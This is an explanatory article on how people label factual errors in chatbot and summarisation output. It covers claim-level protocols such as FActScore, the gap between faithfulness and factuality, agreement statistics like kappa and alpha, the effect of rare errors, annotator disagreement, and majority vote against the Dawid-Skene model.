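# Human annotation of factual errors and the limits of the gold standard

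## What a human label of a factual error is, and how agreement is measured

In human annotation of factual errors, people read a text, usually one that an AI system wrote, and mark the statements that are wrong. Researchers need it because language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent text that mixes true and false statements. The false or unsupported statements are called hallucinations, and their share of a model's output is its hallucination rate.

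Before anyone can count factual errors, someone has to decide which statements are wrong. In much of the research, an annotator, a person who labels text, makes this decision. The label that researchers then treat as correct is called the gold label. Software can check text faster and more cheaply, but its developers compare its results with gold labels to show that it works. A study with no annotators of its own therefore often depends on labels made by someone else's annotators. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. It describes human evaluation as the field's gold standard and points out that better automatic metrics require human labels.

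A checker can look useful or useless depending on the reference it is scored against. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to medical questions and had an LLM judge flag the sections that contained errors. An LLM judge is a language model that labels text in place of or alongside a person. When they scored the judge against the sections on which all human annotators agreed, 2% of its flags counted as correct. They then had medical experts review the disputed sections, including those that only the judge had flagged, and against this reference 90% of the same flags counted as correct. Part of the increase arose because the experts were reviewing the judge's own flags, and fresh runs of the judge scored lower.

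### From an answer to a rate

Suppose a chatbot, asked about Marie Curie, replies: "Marie Curie came from Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre, and won a second Nobel Prize, in medicine, in 1911." An annotator starts by splitting the sentence into claims, single statements that can each be true or false:

1. Curie came from Warsaw.
2. She won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
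3. She shared that prize with her husband Pierre.
4. She won a second Nobel Prize.
5. The second prize came in 1911.
6. The second prize was in medicine.

Three annotators look for evidence, for example in an encyclopaedia, and label each claim "supported" or "not supported". All three reject claim 6, because the second prize was in chemistry. They disagree on claim 3, because half of the 1903 prize went to Henri Becquerel. One annotator thinks the wording leaves him out, while the other two accept it. Under a majority vote, the answer contains one error in six claims, a rate of 17%. If one objection is enough to count a claim as an error, it contains two, a rate of 33%. Dividing the answer into larger claims, with everything about the second prize in one claim, would give one error in four. A protocol that labelled whole answers would count this one as wrong.

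The procedure follows one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed for biographies in *FActScore*. They had three AI systems of the time write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, starting from a language model's draft. Other freelancers checked each fact against the English Wikipedia and labeled it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". The work cost about $4 per biography. They labeled facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single label for such a sentence would either mark its true parts as unsupported or require a "partly supported" category, which people apply inconsistently.

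The score is the number of supported facts divided by all facts, averaged over the answers a system gave. A system can raise its score by answering less often, since refusals don't count, or by including fewer facts in each answer. The score also depends on whether irrelevant facts count toward the total. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% with them included, but the published shares imply a score closer to 65% without them.

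Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts count equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, repeats them. These assumptions hold only roughly for biographies and Wikipedia. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had labelled "not supported" in the output of Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. Three of the labels were mistakes, typically because the information was somewhere other than the subject's own Wikipedia page. Five of the facts were matters of opinion, and Wikipedia was inconsistent about one.

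### Faithfulness and factuality

Checking a claim about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes against an encyclopaedia tests factuality, which is a text's agreement with the facts of the world. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with a given source document, whether or not the source is right, and it is what a reader needs from a summary of an article. If a newspaper wrongly reported that Curie's second prize was in medicine, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful but not factual.

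The reverse case, a true statement that the source does not support, is common. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but one system's summary correctly put it in 2016. The researchers call additions with no basis in the source extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source, as when another system's summary described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely main rival, as a "former London mayor".

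A summary can say something its article does not support and still be true, so the team ran two labelling tasks with different evidence. For faithfulness, three trained annotators compared each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries with its article and marked the words that the article did not support. BBC journalists had written 500 of these summaries, and in 76.9% of those, all three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word, which counts as a hallucination by this definition. For factuality, three annotators judged whether the 1,869 machine-written summaries with marked words were true, and they could also use Wikipedia and Google Search. The team presumed that the journalists' summaries were true, which would put their hallucination rate close to zero by this second definition, and left them out of the task.

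Published rates mostly concern faithfulness. Of the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, only seven compared outputs with outside knowledge, and for 11 they could not tell what the annotators had checked against. *FActScore* falls between checking faithfulness and checking against outside knowledge, because it defines truth relative to a source that users trust. In practice, its factuality score measures support from Wikipedia, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts as an error.

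Every protocol therefore has to specify the unit that receives a label, the set of labels, the evidence annotators may use, the number of annotators, and how to combine their answers. These choices were quite different in three of the studies above.

| Study | Unit | Labels | Evidence | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Words within a one-sentence summary, then the whole summary | Intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination, then true or false | The article, then also Wikipedia and web search | Three per summary |
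| Min and colleagues | Atomic fact | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | English Wikipedia | One, with a second for 10% of the data |
| Cecil and Freedman | Section of a chatbot answer, divided at line breaks | Error or no error, derived from finer labels | Medical professionals' own knowledge; at least one source for students and AI researchers | One to eight per answer |

The last row describes first-pass annotation, the independent labelling before any review. Hallucination rates from different rows are not comparable, even for the same model.

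### Measuring agreement

Annotators who work independently do not always choose the same label. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often they do. Researchers who report it usually do so as evidence that their labels are reliable, meaning that other people with the same instructions would produce much the same labels. Schmidtová and colleagues found no agreement figure in 27 of the 64 evaluations they examined.

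The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items on which two annotators match divided by the number of items. Its weakness is that some matches come about by chance. Two people who label at random, with two equally likely labels, will agree half the time. If both choose "no error" 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90% of items without reading any of them. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the standard correction, which most of the common coefficients share:

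kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. If each annotator marks 10% of passages as errors, they would by chance both mark a passage 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%.

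Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It measures agreement on an item as the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. On the disputed claim about Pierre Curie, one pair out of three agrees, which gives 0.33, and the average over all six claims is 0.89. Chance agreement is estimated from all the annotators' pooled labels. Artstein and Poesio explain that this pooling makes Fleiss's kappa a generalisation of an older measure, Scott's pi, and not of Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

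Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For unordered categories, it is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa. Its advantages are that it can handle missing labels and can treat a disagreement between "minor error" and "major error" as less serious than one between "no error" and "major error". Researchers have to choose how much weight each kind of disagreement gets, and different choices give different alphas for the same labels.

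### Why rare errors lower kappa

In a hypothetical example, two annotators read the same 1,000 passages. In one version errors are rare, and in the other about half the passages contain one. In both versions the annotators disagree on 160 passages, and each marks an error in 80 that the other leaves unmarked.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 20 | 420 |
| Both mark none | 820 | 420 |
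| Only one marks an error | 160 | 160 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

With rare errors, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. With common errors, it is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. Both cases have the same number of disagreements, so the difference in kappa comes entirely from how often errors occur.

A formula in Artstein and Poesio makes the drop easier to understand. When both annotators mark the same number of passages, kappa equals the share of A's marked passages that B also marks, minus the share of A's unmarked passages that B marks. In the rare-error version, B marks 20 of the 100 passages A marked (20%) and 80 of the 900 A left unmarked (about 9%), so kappa is about 0.11. In the common-error version, the two shares are 84% and 16%, so kappa is about 0.68.

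The same thing happens in real data. In Cecil and Freedman's medical answers, pairs of first-pass annotators both marked an error 2% of the time, both marked none 82% of the time and disagreed the remaining 16% of the time, and alpha was 0.15. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how AI systems extract legal reasoning, raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time on one scale, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores had the same value.

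Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises the complaint that kappa unrealistically treats annotators as if they always guessed, and so gives no credit when two skilled people agree because they both recognise the common category. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, as more stable when one label dominates. On the rare-error table, AC1 is about 0.80 and kappa is 0.11. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because they take reliability to mean being able to tell categories apart. People who label almost everything "no error" without looking will agree often and be right often, even if they cannot tell an error from a correct statement.

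An example in Artstein (2012), *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, supports the defence of kappa. Two psychiatrists assess 1,000 patients. They agree that 990 are normal, and each diagnoses paranoia in five patients whom the other considers normal. They agree on 99% of cases, but kappa is slightly below zero, and nothing in those figures suggests that either can recognise paranoia. For factual errors, the defence seems to be the stronger argument, because the annotators' task is to find the errors. If a second annotator confirms only one mark in five, that is weak support for any particular mark.

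A kappa reported alone is still uninformative. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinarians who agreed on the left eyes of 53 out of 60 dogs, with a kappa of 0.18. When the team rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, the same 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each category, which in the original data was 94% for dogs that passed and 22% for dogs that failed. The same calculation on the rare-error table gives 91% for clean passages and 20% for errors, which is far more informative than the overall agreement of 84% or the kappa of 0.11.

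Fixed thresholds for acceptable agreement have the same problem. Computational linguists have often treated 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, while many medical researchers accept 0.4. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Both versions of the invented case have 160 disagreements, but the version with common errors scores just above 0.67 and the version with rare errors scores far below it.

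### Agreement and correctness

Suppose that 50 of the 820 passages that both annotators left unmarked contain an error that neither knew enough to notice. Percent agreement would still be 84% and kappa would still be 0.11. Agreement coefficients are calculated only from the labels, so they cannot detect an error that every annotator misses. Artstein compares this to a thermometer that gives consistent readings but is miscalibrated. The possibility is realistic, since Cecil and Freedman's reviewers confirmed many errors that first-pass annotators had missed.

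Annotators can share blind spots because they have the same training, or because they all lack it. Artstein cites research on how people read hedged phrases in medical notes, such as "could represent pneumonia". Readers with medical training thought the phrases expressed a higher likelihood than other readers did. Each group may be consistent within itself, but one is probably closer to what the doctor meant. Haste can also create shared blind spots. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. Agreement between annotators who differ is therefore stronger evidence that a label is correct. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree. The advice they do agree on deserves more confidence than advice shared by two like-minded analysts.

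Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. It may reflect careless work, vague instructions, or a claim that competent people can read in two ways, like the one about Pierre Curie. How disagreements are counted can greatly change a hallucination rate. In the rare-error table, 2% of passages count as containing an error if both annotators must mark it and 18% if one mark is enough, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

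Researchers respond to this in three ways. Some hold that human labels are a sound standard when the protocol is careful, with clear definitions, suitable annotators, good evidence and a review of conflicting labels. Others treat disagreement among annotators as information about the text and its readers, which a single gold label discards. A third group holds that no label is final and that each should be open to challenge on better evidence, whether a person or a model supplies it.

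## The view that careful protocols make human labels a sound standard

Researchers who trust human labels as a standard think that most poor labels come from questions the task's designer left open, and that a better design would settle these questions before labelling starts. Suppose three people each rate the accuracy of a 200-word summary from 1 to 5. Each has to decide how much a wrong date should lower the score, whether a plausible detail that the source never mentions is an error, and how hard to look for evidence. Their ratings can differ even if all three notice the same mistakes.

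*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) is a clear example of this view. It sets out a protocol for people to mark mistakes in texts that software generates from data, and offers the resulting labels as a standard for validating faster and cheaper methods.

### Smaller units

An annotator has less to weigh up when answering a yes-or-no question about one clause than when rating a whole summary, and the answer shows where the error is. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, measured how much this helps. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Of these papers, 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 asked for one judgement of each whole summary, and only 12 reported inter-annotator agreement.

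The team then compared the two kinds of judgement on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one condition, three annotators rated the faithfulness of each whole summary. In the other, three annotators marked every clause as faithful or not, and a summary's score was its share of faithful clauses. For the stories, clause-level judgements reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Across both kinds of text, the average standard deviation fell from 14.0 to 7.8.

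The result for the stories may overstate the benefit, because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier study with different annotators. They collected both kinds of judgement themselves for the biomedical articles, where the standard deviation fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for summaries by systems they had prevented from copying long phrases.

Averaging many small judgements also reduces the spread by itself. If one annotator rejects clauses 3 and 7 of a 20-clause summary and another rejects clauses 5 and 12, both score it 90% but they don't agree on a single error. A stable score is enough for comparing two systems, but testing an error detector requires correct labels on individual claims, and a small standard deviation is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

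The same study also tested annotators on individual clauses. The team planted errors, such as a wrong name or a negation, in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the story did not improve these results. Even with sentences the researchers had chosen by hand, accuracy was 92% and kappa was 0.63. Almost all the annotators the team questioned said they had to read the whole document first.

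Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each annotator judge only a random half. They compared the resulting scores with those from the full set using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. The paper's headline tau for half the judgements is 0.89, which means that about 19 in every 20 pairs of summaries kept their order. However, 0.89 is the top of a 95% interval that starts at 0.78, and some correlation is inevitable because the half is part of the full set. Judging only half also raised the standard deviation by 30 to 40%, although on average it would still be below that of whole-summary ratings.

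Checking small units can miss errors too, because claims that are each true can together make a false paragraph. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One model combined the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley with the date of death of another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football. Wikipedia supports each fact, but no real person matches the whole biography.

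Annotators scored 300 of these biographies in two ways. When they checked each fact separately, the model Llama-13b-chat scored 94.8%. When they checked all the facts that seemed to describe one person against that person's page, it scored 78.4%. Another model, Tulu, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, overtaking Llama-13b-chat. The researchers had chosen ambiguous names on purpose, so ordinary requests would probably produce a smaller gap. Also, supporters of careful protocols would recommend the same remedy, a further rule telling annotators which facts to check together.

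### Ranking instead of rating

When researchers want one judgement of a whole text, the form of the question matters. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared a five-point rating scale with best-worst ranking, in which an annotator sees several summaries of an article and picks the most and the least factually consistent. They hired crowdworkers to judge four systems' summaries of 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

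They reported Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on individual summaries, and split-half reliability, which measures agreement on how the systems compare. For the latter, they divided the annotations into two groups and correlated the results. A value near 1 means that the two groups agree on which systems are better. They also tried a ten-point scale and a version of the ranking in which annotators said how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

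| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst ranking | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst ranking with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, ranking was clearly more reliable than rating. The crowdworkers gave many of those summaries a 4 or a 5, so the ratings barely separated them, whereas ranking required the workers to choose between them. The XSum summaries varied more in quality, and rating was about as reliable as ranking on them.

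Some of the unreliability came from individual annotators being inconsistent, rather than from differences of opinion between them. When 43 of the crowdworkers repeated their work a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points.

The comparison is good evidence that design matters, since the texts stayed the same and only the question changed. It is much weaker evidence that design is enough to make human labels a sound standard, because no protocol raised alpha above 0.31 and the split-half figures cover only four systems. Ranking also cannot produce a hallucination rate, because the worst of four accurate summaries may contain no error.

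### Qualification tests and the FActScore annotators

A qualification test should help because it removes careless or unsuited annotators before they produce any labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a two-step test for crowdworkers who evaluate summaries. Only 12 of 200 workers passed, although all had met the platform's basic requirements. On a longer task meant to test endurance, the 12 agreed with each other more than expert annotators did. But the screening mainly aimed for agreement, and such a test could favour people who share the same habits. The paper leaves it to future work to build a larger pool of annotators who are both consistent and correct.

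Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as an expertise to check the biographies in *FActScore*. They gave each freelancer a two-hour qualification test and paid 15 to 25 US dollars an hour. Each freelancer checked three biographies of the same person together, one from each AI system, to save time on research. On the tenth of the data that two freelancers labelled, the two agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity.

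These are raw percentages, but little of the agreement is due to chance, because errors were common in this material. If the double-labelled facts had the same mix of labels as the rest, the kappas would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. These values are good by the usual thresholds and far above anything in the comparison of rating and ranking. Biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of names, dates and jobs.

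Min and colleagues attributed 21% of the remaining disagreements to annotators' mistakes and about 70% to facts that were debatable. One such fact was that the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer". He was not known as one, but he had produced a music video. Researchers could write a guideline on whether a single production counts. Annotators would then agree more often, but the error rate would depend on which rule they had been given.

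### Fixed evidence

Two people who search the web for evidence may find different pages and reach different verdicts, each reasonable given what they found. If the protocol fixes the evidence, they can differ only in how they read it. *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers, took this approach. Annotators saw the opening section of the Wikipedia page on the claim's main subject and of the pages linked from it, and they could add other Wikipedia pages. They then had to judge whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false. The stated purpose of this guideline was to keep annotators consistent with each other.

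The disadvantage is that true claims can be missing from the evidence. Min and colleagues tested this by searching the whole web for 30 facts about little-known people that their annotators had labelled "not supported" in ChatGPT's biographies. They found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which Google Books mentioned but Wikipedia did not. If the same share of all ChatGPT's unsupported facts had support elsewhere on the web, its score would rise by about three percentage points.

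In a later study, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) let annotators use the open web from the start. Three people checked all 786 facts in 18 new biographies generated by three more recent models. Each had 40 minutes of training and labelled 50 practice items, which the researchers reviewed. All three agreed on 685 facts (87%), and Fleiss's kappa was 0.77. Annotators who chose their own evidence therefore still agreed well, at least on biographies.

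Zhao and colleagues then ran the automatic version of FActScore, in which a language model replaces the annotators and relies on Wikipedia alone. It matched the majority of the open-web annotators on only 70% of the facts. Their own method, which searched Google when Wikipedia offered no support, matched them on 89%. The narrower evidence probably accounts for much of the difference, although the new method also rewrote unclear facts before searching. The 70% result shows that it can be misleading to read "Wikipedia does not support this" as "this is false". It does not measure how accurately people labelled the original biographies, because nobody relabelled their work in this study.

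### A second review

Adjudication should help because reviewers can give more time to doubtful items and look at evidence the first annotators never saw. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a review of this kind, carried out on the FEVER claims after a competition between automatic fact-checkers. Volunteers examined sentences that the competing systems had submitted as evidence. They found three claims with a wrong "supported" or "refuted" label, and 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that the new sentences could settle, 44 as supported and 43 as refuted.

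These counts are not error rates for the collection, because the organisers had favoured claims that many systems labelled differently from the annotators. The imbalance between 3 and 87 still fits with how annotators reach their labels. An annotator who marks a claim as supported has found a passage that anyone can check, so a careful protocol can make these labels fairly secure. A label of "not enough information" is only as reliable as the annotator's search for evidence. Similarly, the true facts that the FActScore team recovered from the web had all been labelled "not supported".

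### A protocol that combines the remedies

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) combined most of these remedies to build JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 labelled claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. They started with 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Two language models from a pool of eleven answered each question, and another model split the answers into claims.

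The team decided in advance which sources could count as evidence. Their list covers 1,397 web domains, each vetted by an outside institution, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites because an article there might give away the verdict. For each claim, all annotators worked from the same set of up to ten pages.

Each label also has a reference time, the date on which it is meant to be correct. This was the day the team collected the evidence, unless the claim specified a time. The answers to 46% of the questions can change, for instance when a company or ministry changes its policy. Without a date, two annotators who worked months apart could disagree even though both were right, and a later user could not tell whether a label was out of date.

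For a verdict of supported or refuted, annotators normally had to record the page they had used and quote the deciding passage. If they chose refuted, they also marked the smallest part of the claim that had to be corrected to make it true. This discourages verdicts based on a hunch and lets a reviewer check a label without repeating the search. Claims that something has not happened were an exception. Annotators labelled them as supported if none of the pages (at most ten) mentioned the event.

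Three professional annotators judged every claim independently. When one found evidence and the others chose "not enough info", the protocol kept the label with evidence. A majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted". These rules resolved 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Giving priority to evidence makes sense if annotators' usual mistake is overlooking a passage, but it also lets one annotator who misreads a passage overrule two who correctly found no evidence.

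This process cost about US$7.50 a claim, for nine minutes of work across the three annotators. At an average of 11 claims per answer, checking one chatbot answer cost about $85. The FActScore annotation, which mostly used one annotator per fact, cost 10 to 15 cents a fact. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in care, but the price gap suggests why large collections seldom have the more expensive labels.

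To validate the result, Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators relabel 50 claims. Both new labels matched the gold label for 94% of the claims. But the new annotators received the passage on which the original judgement rested, so they did not have to search, compare sources or decide when to stop looking, which are the steps where the original annotators were most likely to diverge. The 94% shows that people read a selected passage in the same way, but it gives little evidence that the first annotators selected the right one. Such a check cannot reveal a decisive page that all of them missed. Agreement among the three original annotators would have been more informative, but the paper does not report it. With only 50 claims, the 94% is also imprecise (95% interval about 84% to 98%).

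### The objection from practice

Few published evaluations take this much care, or at least few document it. Two surveys counted how often researchers report the details readers need to judge their labels. One is Schmidtová and colleagues' survey of 64 hallucination evaluations. The other, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written texts for accuracy or for other qualities such as coherence.

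| Detail reported | 64 hallucination evaluations | 284 papers on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 83% | 77% |
| Guidelines for annotators | 72% | About half |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 58% | 46% |
| Annotators' pay | 42% | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 34% | 22% |

Only eight of the 64 hallucination evaluations gave all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues considered essential, and six showed annotators' worked examples. Nineteen did not state what qualifications the annotators needed. Mei and colleagues checked papers against a list of 20 items and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. The median paper reported seven, even though the team gave credit for any information at all. No paper justified its sample size with a power analysis, the standard calculation of how large a sample a study needs to detect a difference.

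Supporters of careful protocols reply that these figures discredit common practice but not the method. Both survey teams agree. Schmidtová and colleagues still regard well-designed human evaluation as essential, and Mei and colleagues want it held to a higher standard, particularly because researchers increasingly use human labels to test LLM judges. Missing details also don't prove a lack of care, since some researchers may have written good guidelines and left them out of the paper.

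The reply is convincing about what careful protocols can achieve. The FActScore annotation and the clause-level experiments show that people can label some kinds of text consistently when the task is clear. But the reply does not help anyone who has to rely on existing labels with no record of how they were made. The published agreement figures may also be skewed towards good results. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the 37 hallucination evaluations that reported it, medium in 15 and low in two, and they suspect that researchers with poor agreement tend to leave it out.

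Some evidence also suggests that care does not always produce agreement. Mei and colleagues wrote definitions for every item on their list, refined them over four rounds and trained their readers for three weeks. The readers then answered yes-or-no questions about what a paper reports, such as whether it states the annotators' pay. On a test of five papers, they matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The test was small, but the questions concerned only what the papers reported, and the readers had the definitions, training and feedback that supporters of careful protocols recommend.

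## The view that disagreement among annotators is information

Supporters of careful protocols see the disagreement that remains after training as a problem they have not yet solved. Other researchers expect some disagreement under any protocol, because competent people can read the same sentence in different ways. They object that a single gold label hides this disagreement. When two annotators accept a claim and a third rejects it, a majority vote gives the same label as when all three accept it, so later users of the data cannot tell the two cases apart.

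In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) makes the general case that disagreement among annotators is information. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Variation may arise because a text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people hold different opinions, or several answers are correct. Plank classes slips of attention as errors rather than variation. When a data set has only one label per item, systems learn to give one answer where people give several, and are penalized for giving a defensible alternative. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, at least for part of the data, and to score systems against the range of human answers as well as the most common one.

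### Judgements that stay divided

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators make a similar judgement when they check whether an article supports a statement in its summary. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing collections and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers assumed the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

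If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the true answer, with a wider hump for harder pairs. If people read the sentence in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps, and both should reappear in other people's ratings. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one limited to a single hump and one that could use several. When the second model used more than one hump, it generally predicted the unseen ratings better than the first. In 20% of the pairs, a second hump accounted for more than a fifth of the weight. People were divided, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Collecting more ratings would measure the size of the two groups more precisely but would not settle such a case.

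Missing context might explain the division, since people fill gaps differently. In a further experiment, workers judged single words, the same words in sentences, or a sentence after a full paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts could also raise the variance, but it should not split people into distinct groups, and the several-hump model's advantage also grew between words and sentences. That advantage did not grow further with paragraphs, so the last increase in variance may well be due to fatigue.

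The 20% figure is not an estimate for factual errors. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted to know what people infer without detailed guidance. A guideline on "swatting" would have removed that split.

### Claims that are ambiguous given their evidence

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) found in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* that annotators disagree in fact-checking too. Crowdworkers rewrote about 11,000 yes-or-no questions from a search engine as claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". Annotators then read sections of a relevant Wikipedia page and judged whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Two people read every section, and three more read it if either of the first two had found evidence.

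According to the Wikipedia page, sweet sausage differs from mild sausage because it contains sweet basil. A shopper avoiding chilli could reasonably call the two the same, and a cook could reasonably disagree.

Annotators agreed completely in 63,201 cases. They split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248. Fleiss's kappa was 0.36. The team had given annotators a qualification quiz, reviewed each person's first 100 tasks and checked samples every day. Only 3.2% of the reviewed work broke the guidelines, so carelessness about the guidelines cannot explain most of the disagreement.

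Missed evidence may account for more of the disagreement. Most conflicts involved the neutral label, which an annotator would also choose after overlooking a passage. Agreement was higher in article introductions (kappa 0.52), where relevant information is denser and easier to find. Direct conflicts between "supported" and "refuted" are better evidence of ambiguity, because both annotators must have found something they considered decisive.

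The claims could also be incomplete. For 15% of them, one section of the page supported the claim and another refuted it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. Thorne and colleagues at first reduced all the conflicting answers to single labels. In a later version of the paper, retitled *AmbiFC*, they kept the conflicts, treating them as ambiguity, and trained systems to predict the distribution of answers.

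### When a majority vote works

Anyone who wants one label per claim needs a rule for combining the answers. Majority vote is the simplest, and it improves on individual annotators if they make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time. If each annotator labels 80% of claims correctly, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding annotators lowers accuracy to 35% with three and 32% with five.

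For factual errors, the second condition has to hold separately for wrong claims and correct claims. Suppose an annotator flags 30% of the errors and 1% of the correct claims in a text where 20% of claims are wrong. This person labels 85% of all claims correctly but catches fewer than half of the errors. A majority of three such annotators would catch fewer errors than one of them alone.

### The Dawid-Skene model

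A vote counts "error" and "no error" equally, although one can be much stronger evidence than the other. If an annotator seldom raises false alarms but often misses errors, their flagging a claim is strong evidence of an error, while their passing it is only weak evidence that it is correct. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that accounts for this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as estimating the true labels and each annotator's reliability together.

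Suppose three annotators like the one above each have a recall of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and the prevalence of errors is 0.2. One flags a claim and the other two pass it.

- If the claim is wrong, the probability of these three answers is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147.
- If the claim is right, it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098.

Multiplying each figure by how common such claims are gives 0.2 × 0.147 = 0.0294 for an error and 0.8 × 0.0098 = 0.0078 for a correct claim. The probability of an error given the answers (the posterior probability) is therefore 0.0294 / (0.0294 + 0.0078), or about 0.79, although a majority vote would record "no error".

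| Annotators who flag the claim | Majority vote | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No error | 0.08 |
| One | No error | 0.79 |
| Two | Error | 0.99 |
| Three | Error | Over 0.99 |

The result for a single flag depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If annotators flagged 5% of correct claims instead of 1%, the probability would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, and the majority vote would be the better guess.

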